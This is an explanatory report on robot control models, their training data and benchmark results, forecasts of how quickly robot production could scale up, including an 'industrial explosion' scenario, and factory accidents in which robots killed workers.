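Large models also tend to be slow. The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second, too few for many delicate tasks. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a remedy that pairs a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast one that adjusts the movement 200 times a second. Figure has since added a third layer for balance and coordination, according to *Introducing Helix 02*.

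Memory, which the model at Erlangen lacked, has improved too. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence, an American developer that supplies models to many robot companies, announced a version with short-term and long-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes.

### Where the training data comes from

Language models produce text, so developers could train chatbots on text, such as web pages, that people had already written for other reasons. Robot models have to produce joint movements, which hardly anyone had a reason to record. A video of someone opening a jar shows the path of the hand, but not how hard the fingers press or which joint angles a robot with a different hand would need to get the same result.

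Teleoperation avoids both problems because it records the exact commands that moved the robot. But it is expensive, since every hour of data takes an hour of both an operator's and a robot's time. The recordings also reflect the operators' habits. An operator usually watches the scene directly, not through the robot's cameras, so the recordings rarely show a robot moving a camera to see around an obstacle.

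Recording training data costs less when people don't need a robot to do it. For *RDT2*, a model meant to control different robot arms without retraining, researchers used a portable hand-held device to collect more than 10,000 hours of household tasks. Figure goes further and uses recordings of ordinary human activity. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* that the company planned to spend about a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. The Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* that, according to Figure, this collection, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of footage every second. At that rate, Index would add about 50,000 hours a day and pass RDT2's total in under five hours. An hour of Index is probably less useful for training, though, because software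 still has to translate human movements into a robot's.

An early test suggested that robots can translate some of what people do on video into their own movements. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's robots could find their way through cluttered rooms after training only on first-person human video. But navigation doesn't involve grasping, where human and robot hands differ most.

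Simulation is the cheapest way to train robots, and it works well for balance and walking. Figure trained its balance layer in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, varying the conditions so that it would also work on real robots. Simulators model friction, cloth and thin plastic less accurately, and these matter a great deal in packing and laundry.

### Learning from deployment

The remaining source of data is the robot's own work. Physical Intelligence writes that with demonstrations alone, it isn't hard to make a robot succeed half of the time, but it is very hard to make it succeed every time. A demonstrator shows the job going well, so once the robot drifts a few centimetres off course, it faces a situation that appears in none of the recordings, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

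To address this, the company introduced a method called Recap in November 2025. The robot first learns from demonstrations. It then attempts the job, and a person takes over when something goes wrong, which produces examples of recovery. Finally, it practises by itself. A second model estimates whether each action made success more or less likely than expected, and training uses those estimates to teach the robot to favour the better actions.

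Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two customers in February. Weave runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to its model's general training, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses, and one of them worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. The customers wrote these accounts themselves, and a single filmed shift may not be typical.

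Weave's result shows that a company's own data improves its own robots, but not whether data from a laundry would improve a packing robot. That second question matters more for Liu's idea that a shared model could spread automation quickly across industries. The closest evidence comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7*, released in April 2026, which enabled a new type of robot to fold laundry although no training data showed that robot doing so. The company describes this as a first sign that the model can recombine skills.

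Since October, outside developers have been able to adapt Physical Intelligence's models themselves. They collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, took four days to get the robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). In the same announcement, the company acknowledges that warehouse automation or robotic surgery still takes an entire company, and that some users had trouble with network connections because the model runs in the cloud.

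### Language models at the controls

Until this autumn, developers mostly used general language models to plan and left the movements to other software. Anthropic found that frontier models could not control a humanoid without a separately trained movement model, although on a good run one could pick a plate off a counter and set it on a stove. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, can specify the exact positions a gripper should reach, and it briefly led a benchmark that also ranks specialised robot models.

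*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. The model received no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits and camera positions, and in some cases advice on where to grip. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. It was also slow. On the humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and one handling task took over an hour.

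GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in tests by XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company. XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% in November, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

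*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot models, puts language models in first and second place, ahead of every system designed for robots. The best model's odds of outscoring π0, a 2024 robot model, doubled about every five months until September and have doubled about every five weeks since. Three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and most of the jump in Playground's figures comes from two models released eight days apart.

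The two approaches can also be combined. GPT-6 Astra completed 54% of tasks on RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot handling, when it reviewed and corrected the movements that a specialised model proposed and could consult notes it had made from demonstrations. With neither the notes nor the specialised model, it completed 16%. The specialised model alone completed 7%. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the Chinese robot maker Galbot, reports 48% for a similar pairing on part of the same benchmark.

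### What the main tests measured

In September, Figure ran the largest published test of robots in unfamiliar homes, using its Helix 2.5 model. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A comparison model without Index completed 9%, as Salvador (2026) also reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

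Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. When tidying a living room, for example, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere.

Both models had the same design and the same recordings of the chores, so the comparison isolates the effect of Index well. However, the model that scored 9% started from random settings, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from an existing vision-language model. The gap therefore shows that human recordings are far better than no general training, but it does not show a sixfold improvement over Helix 02.

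Simulated tests allow many more comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid on ten household and light industrial tasks, after five practice runs at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. *RoboDojo* (2026) contains 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. By 1 December, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led its main simulation ranking with 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

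| Model and task | Setting | Trials | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, three chores | 30 unfamiliar homes | 420 | Whole chore done, no safety intervention | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, placing rigid objects | Real robots | 18 | A person judges the outcome | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra, inserting a plug | Three types of real robot | 11 | A person judges the outcome | 0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 16 varied tasks | Two-armed real robots | 480 | Average completion rate | 41% |
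| GPT-6.2 Astra, ten tasks | Simulated humanoid | 100 | Goal fully reached | 61% |
| Manifold AI's model, RoboDojo | Simulation | 42 tasks | Average completion rate | 36% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.6, packing orders | Customer's warehouse | One shift | Autonomy | 96.4% |

### Why success rates mislead

The rules of a test can affect the score more than the choice of model does. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 16% in its plain form and 82% when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. With those allowances, an attempt lasted more than three hours on average. Extra attempts carry little risk in a simulator, where nothing breaks. The joint research team found that on real robots, a gripper that pressed too hard on a table could trigger a protective stop, and overheating motors ended two runs.

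Small failure rates also add up over long jobs. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the whole job, the robot completes about 82% of its jobs (0.99²⁰).

| Success at each step | Completed jobs of 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

The same arithmetic can make a robot look worse than it is. A robot that puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear a room of 14 toys in only 56% of trials. So Figure's overall score is consistent with a fairly high success rate for single movements, and a small increase in that rate would raise the score considerably.

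The calculation assumes that the robot never notices and corrects a mistake. If it caught every failed step and retried it once, each step would succeed 99.99% of the time, and all 20 steps would succeed 99.8% of the time. If it noticed only half of its failures, the 20-step success rate would be about 90%. Checking the result therefore matters almost as much as a better grip, and robots are still weak at it. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in a picture, and the mug ended up on the table. Retrying also can't fix some mistakes, such as spilled liquid.

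Small samples also make the success rates uncertain. Seventeen successes in 18 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%. To be reasonably sure that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, far more than in any of the tests above.

### What a plant measures

A plant manager needs to know how many good parts a machine makes in an hour and how much help it needs. The usual measures are cycle time (the time from one finished part to the next), interventions per hour, and uptime (the share of scheduled time the machine is running).

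Suppose a production line needs 60 parts an hour. A robot takes 50 seconds per part, a person spends three minutes fixing each failure, and the robot runs 90% of the time.

| | 98% of attempts succeed | 95% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per part | 53.6 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Interventions per running hour | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Parts per scheduled hour | 60 | 55 |

The first robot just keeps up with the line and the second holds it up, but on most benchmarks, both would count as having nearly solved the task. Playground, for example, tracks the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 25% to 43% in three months, which is rapid progress, but few factories would accept an 80% success rate.

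Ultra's packing robot is much closer to useful work than the language models are, by the measures a plant would use. If its 96.4% autonomy is the share of working time it runs without human help, as in Weave's results, it would need about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after several robots, provided they didn't all need help at once.

Language models are still too slow and expensive for most of this work. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's comparison, the best model finishes about one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground projects that if the pace of improvement since September lasts another year, the model will finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. That would still cost $240 an hour, while the jobs that robots could mostly take over pay about $20 an hour,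 based on the average salary given by Yee and colleagues. The projection assumes that single attempts get no cheaper, but the price of computing could fall a lot.

### Demonstrations, pilots and paid work

Robot companies describe very different stages of progress in similar terms. Figure's work in 30 homes was a demonstration, because the company chose the chores and the residents weren't paying for them, but it was an unusually careful one.

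A pilot tests whether a machine suits a customer's site. BMW has tried an earlier humanoid robot from Figure at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The logistics company GXO has an agreement with the humanoid maker Apptronik for up to 1,000 robots, subject to trials. Google has given selected testers a version of its Gemini Robotics 2 model that runs on the robot itself, without a network, according to *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review by the software vendor eesel AI.

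Robots already do paid work, mostly in narrow jobs. Ultra says it has robots earning revenue across the United States and is heading towards hundreds of installations. Weave's robots fold clothes for businesses in the Bay Area. Actor, another company that uses Physical Intelligence's models, runs a wheel loader that fills dump trucks on a commercial site with nobody inside, though someone may be supervising remotely. Amazon's stowing robot has probably done more work than any of these.

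Physical Intelligence had no revenue in late October, when it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Tesla is shelving some electric car models to make room for its Optimus humanoid, according to *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Valuations and production plans show what investors and managers expect, but they aren't evidence that a robot can do a job.

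### The dispute over dexterity

Moravec's paradox, that skills people find easy are often the hardest to automate, still describes these machines well. In Artificial Analysis' simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra added numbers on an abacus and played melodies on a toy piano without failing. Yet all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none had any laundry in the washing machine at the end of an attempt.

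Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba, argues that video cannot teach dexterity because it doesn't record what the hand feels. Several researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine hold a similar view about force. Most current models learn which positions to move through, but not how hard to push. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT explained that a robot can get around this by moving slowly. That is partly why the Atlas humanoid is slow at handling car parts but graceful when it touches only the floor. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas for years, said that no useful autonomous humanoid will rely on position alone. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks vision-language-action models are the wrong design altogether.

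Others think better control will achieve more than the sceptics expect. Russ Tedrake, also at MIT, points out that today's hardware is very capable when a person operates it remotely. Remote operators often feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so touch can't be essential for everything they do. But they have handled things all their lives, so they can guess at forces that a model has never learned. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised by how much they could do with position alone, though she too expects that opening a bottle will need more. Some makers are adding touch sensors, including Figure, whose latest humanoid has them in its fingertips, along with cameras in its palms.

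Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that robots are about 100,000 years of data behind language models. Very roughly, Index would need almost 50 years to fill that gap at the rate Figure gives. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots doing useful work and collecting data while they do it, which is close to what Ultra and Weave are doing.

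GPT-6 Astra controlled eight kinds of robot without a demonstration from any of them, which weakens the argument from data. Playground suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their newest models specifically for robots, but cannot confirm this from public results. Either way, general knowledge seems to make up for missing robot data in deciding what to pick up and where to put it. It has helped much less with contact, as the 11 failed attempts with a plug suggest.

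Poor vision may explain some failures that look like clumsiness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 leading models questions that people find easy. The best models got nearly all of them right on a single try, but errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to correct those. The test involved no robots, so this evidence is indirect. Similar evidence comes from a simulated robot contest in which noisy or partly blocked camera images lowered the scores of all four language models, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

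Some of these failures have a simple solution. When the joint research team asked GPT-6 Astra to put a flower in a vase using a single robot arm, the only close-up camera was on the wrist, above the flower, and did not show the vase's opening. The flower ended up on the table. On a robot with two arms, the model moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and then put the flower in.

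## How fast robots could be built

A company can send a better control model to every connected robot overnight, but this doesn't increase the number of robots. Once a developer has trained a language model, the same chips can run many copies of it. Even after perfecting a robot, a company has to buy motors, gears, sensors and a battery for each additional one, assemble them in a factory, and keep spare parts and mechanics near the customer. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, describes building a prototype, designing it for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance as "entirely separate challenges", according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

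### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the world's output of five kinds of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
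| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière trust the humanoid trend least, because doubling output from a few hundred is easy and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Four-legged robots, used mainly for inspection and security, are a better guide to how fast a new kind of robot can spread. Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics, the American pioneer, by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

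Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). It forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint's full-year forecast implies that output is doubling about every seven months. If it were still doubling every six months, the 2026 total would be about 64,000.

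Few of these robots do production work. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and recording training data, and another 19% to guiding and serving visitors. Factories received 13% and warehouses 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. A Counterpoint analyst cited in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) says even these are mostly in trials, and expects wider industrial use in the first half of 2027.

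Other counts differ widely. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry committee's count for China alone that is almost twice Counterpoint's count for the whole world. Growth rates are most reliable when both of the counts being compared come from the same firm.

### What a surge in demand could do

If robots could suddenly do most manual work, customers would want far more of them than manufacturers could make. To estimate how quickly production could catch up, Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars, which have forced industries to expand rapidly. They compared the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock.

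| Case | Yearly growth factor before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

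Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Output of quadruped robots now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by the speed-up gives an annual growth factor of 3.2 to 5.1, which they express as a doubling every five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get a doubling every 10 to 16 months.

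Robot production could grow faster or slower than the examples in the table suggest. It could grow faster because robots that can replace manual labour would be worth more to buyers than anything in the table, so manufacturers could raise more money and would have stronger reasons to overcome obstacles. It could grow slower without the power wartime governments had to order car factories to make tanks. Even with that power, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

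### Factories

Robot output can't rise far above its trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically take six to nine months if funding isn't a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an old car plant is quicker and can take six to ten months in the US.

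Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space the world would need on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume that it will reach 60% of the target, which would make it about as productive per square foot as a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

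The staffing figure looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot, which is reasonable, but the plant they extrapolate from still makes at most a twentieth of its target. Even so, finding workers may not be the main obstacle, since most of the jobs need no advanced skills and companies could train people during construction.

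### The shortage of precision reducers

Parts limit how fast robots can be built more than buildings do. A humanoid robot usually has 20 to 40 reducers, which are sets of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

Manufacturers worldwide make about three million high-precision planetary reducers a year, which suit load-bearing joints such as those of the thigh. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six, so current production is enough for 500,000 robots a year. The humanoid also needs four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Manufacturers make about two million of those a year, also enough for 500,000 robots.

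| Part | Humanoids a year that current world supply could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The real limits are lower, because other industries buy these parts too. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring don't limit production at this scale. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

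Reducer makers can expand production because they don't need clean rooms and their machines have to be accurate only to micrometres, compared with nanometres in chipmaking. Chinese suppliers are also close to the robot companies they sell to, so they can revise designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. In a surge, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

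Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. If other companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and the robots best equipped for delicate work would be the hardest to make in quantity. But warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers.

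### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's projection begins with a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, without superhuman AI directing it or robots helping to build robots. Companies spend much of 2028 adding capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed production for humanoids and quadrupeds. The figures below are annual production rates at the end of 2030.

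| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime comparisons alone would have given 10 to 30 million humanoids. Factory delays and the supply of reducers account for the lower range.

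Without a surge, growth would be much slower. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Reaching that number from 16,000 in 2025 would take one doubling a year.

So far, production is keeping up with the Epoch scenario, in which companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year when the surge begins. Companies made 16,000 in the third quarter, a rate of 64,000 a year. Output would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 in time, and it is currently growing faster than that. The surge is much more doubtful, because it depends on robots becoming able to do most manual jobs within about a year.

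### How cost falls with scale

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Economists call this a learning curve and express it as the percentage by which cost falls each time production doubles. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and assumes that each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, as it did for solar power. Ten doublings would multiply production by about 1,000 and reduce the cost to about $11,000 ($100,000 × 0.8¹⁰).

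Todd cites rates from 5% to 40% in other industries, and over ten doublings the choice makes an enormous difference.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 |
| 10% | $35,000 |
| 20% | $11,000 |
| 30% | $2,800 |
| 40% | $600 |

The comparison with solar panels may be too optimistic. Panels are fairly standardized, whereas robot companies use different parts, so the industry's output could double without doubling orders for any one part. But prices at the bottom of the market are already close to Todd's figure. Binder notes that Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized Optimus.

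At $10,000, a robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds about 40 cents for maintenance and three cents for electricity. His maintenance figure, a third of the purchase price each year, is a guess based on cars, which spend most of the day parked. Even if upkeep cost twice the purchase price every year, the total would be under $3 an hour, far below wages in rich countries.

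Computing could cost much more than the machine. Todd estimates it at up to $10 an hour at first and expects it to become negligible within six years. That starting point is too low for the language models that now control robots best. Playground projects that a year from now they will cost $12 for a three-minute task, or $240 an hour. Smaller models made for robots should cost less to run.

### Could the world make a billion robots a year?

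Todd suggests that car factories could be converted to produce about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each comes to 135 billion kilograms of machinery. If half of that capacity could go into 80-kilogram robots, it would yield about 840 million a year.

The calculation assumes that a kilogram of robot is as easy to make as a kilogram of car, but a plant that can press and weld metal in huge quantities isn't necessarily equipped to cut precision gears. By Epoch's parts list, a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now, and servo motor production would have to grow 220-fold. Denain and Rivière consider at most a 30-fold expansion in reducer production plausible, which would supply 15 million robots.

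Synthetic rubber production grew fastest in the wartime table, by a factor of 4.65 a year. Even at that rate, humanoid production would rise from 50,000 to only about 110 million in five years, a ninth of the target. Todd acknowledges that some other part could become the bottleneck, and that without car factories, going from 10,000 to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past. The five-year figure is credible only with that kind of help.

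### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought presents as a rough note, covers what Epoch left out. It defines an industrial explosion as very fast growth in which automated factories build more automated factories, and outlines three stages the explosion would go through.

In the first stage, people do the physical work under AI direction. They carry cameras and microphones, and software advises each of them and coordinates whole sites. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Ordinary workers would become about twice as productive, running firms as well as today's best would triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplying these three gains probably overstates the total, because good advice can't replace old machinery, and twice as many workers would also need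 more equipment and materials.

Robots then take over the physical work, until the factories can run and multiply without people. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole network could reproduce itself even though no single robot would copy itself. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things very quickly, much as bacteria multiply faster than animals. Forethought offers biological comparisons for this stage but doesn't describe how such machines would be designed.

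### Where the one-year estimate comes from

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that fully automated production could at first double that number in about a year, with today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI.

One way to reach this figure is to calculate how long manufacturers would take to double their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1). Forethought then assumes that superhuman AI would make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less.

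The other way to estimate the speed is to calculate how long a humanoid would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, which would be enormously expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves this, assuming that half of a robot's price currently pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free.

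Both routes depend on large adjustments that nobody has measured. The manufacturing figures give two years without the gain from AI management, and they leave out the mines and power stations that factories need. The second route values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. Forethought gives this route less weight, and its appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

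Binder includes the mines and power stations. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment each industry holds. From these he calculates that if machines did all the work, the whole system could double in roughly a year at the fastest, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. This supports Forethought's estimate but is not fully independent of it, since Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting its first method.

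Fast growth in robot production would come mainly from reinvestment. Suppose an economy has $200 of machines, and each year they make $100 of goods and $20 of them wear out. If people consume $80 of the output, the remaining $20 only replaces the worn-out machines. If all $100 goes into new machines, the stock grows by $80, or 40%, and doubles in about two years. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Robots would remove that restriction. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

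A yearly doubling is slower than the doubling every five to eight months that Denain and Rivière consider possible for quadrupeds. A small industry can grow quickly by drawing workers, materials and machine tools from other industries, but an entire economy has to make its own.

Growth could then speed up, because robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Forethought expects the cost to halve with every one to five doublings of the robot population, and Todd's 20% learning rate implies about three. At that rate, if the first doubling took a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would grow about 500-fold in a little over five years. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually shrink to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations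 in about six weeks. This is weak evidence about robots because, unlike animals, they need chip factories and gear suppliers.

### Objections and replies

Even Binder expects the first years to be slow. He estimates that if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more of them are scarce. He estimates that robot output would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. That is above Epoch's range for humanoids, but Binder counts robots of every kind.

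Supply chains could slow robot production further. Forethought concedes that if one kind of equipment stayed expensive and had no substitute, it could hold back everything else. Binder replies that robots and chips are such a small share of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the growth rate. That addresses high prices but not physical shortages. Industry-wide averages can hide a shortage of one small part, such as a reducer, and paying more won't get companies more of it until someone has built the capacity to make it.

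Energy is a firmer constraint. Power stations need a lot of capital, so Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first, then another two to double again. If countries stopped burning fossil fuels, the whole economy would take closer to two years than one to double. He doesn't expect minerals to stop growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much.

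Wear and tear matters less when output is growing fast. If robots last three years, as Todd assumes, and output doubles every year, the robots due for replacement were built when output was an eighth of today's, so replacing them takes only an eighth of this year's output. If output stops growing, though, replacements eventually take up all of it. Repair is a bigger unknown, because faults vary and fixing them takes adaptable handling, which robots are still poor at.

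Regulation could delay factories, mines and power lines, and Todd thinks a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs. Binder agrees that rules will slow growth but doubts they could stop it everywhere, because production would move to whichever state or country allowed it. This is a reasonable argument that regulation won't permanently stop growth worldwide, but it is less persuasive about speed, since a one-year doubling leaves only months to approve each new site.

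The most serious objection is that nobody has shown full automation to be possible. Forethought and Binder both assume machines that can do every physical job needed to make more machines, including mining, construction and repair. UBTech, one of the largest humanoid makers, said in January 2026 that its latest model was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. Binder suggests that growth could still be rapid if displaced workers took on the remaining tasks. Robots can also help before they can do everything. Robot arms already help make other robots, and Denain and Rivière expect capable humanoids to speed up factory construction and parts production, though only after the first few waves have been built and put to work.

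## How factory robots injure people and how safeguards prevent it

More robots in factories would put more people within reach of moving machinery. Accident records from existing plants, where most robots repeat a fixed program, show a common pattern. A robot stops because of a fault, such as a jammed part or a dirty sensor. A worker enters its cell, the guarded area where it operates, to fix the problem. The robot then starts moving again and strikes the worker or crushes them against something solid.

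### Deaths while clearing a fault

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. The worker then asked the operator to restart the robots to check the adjustment, and watched two full cycles without incident. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces this account from accident record 104653.015 of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

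On 21 September 2026, staff at a plant in Goseong, South Korea, owned by an affiliate of the food company Ottogi, were testing a robot that stacks products on pallets. When a fault appeared, they stopped the machine, dealt with it and told everyone to leave. A contractor's worker in his forties was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet, and nobody noticed him before the restart. The machine crushed his upper body, and he died four days later, as the journalist 설 (2026) reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*. Police and the labour ministry are investigating.

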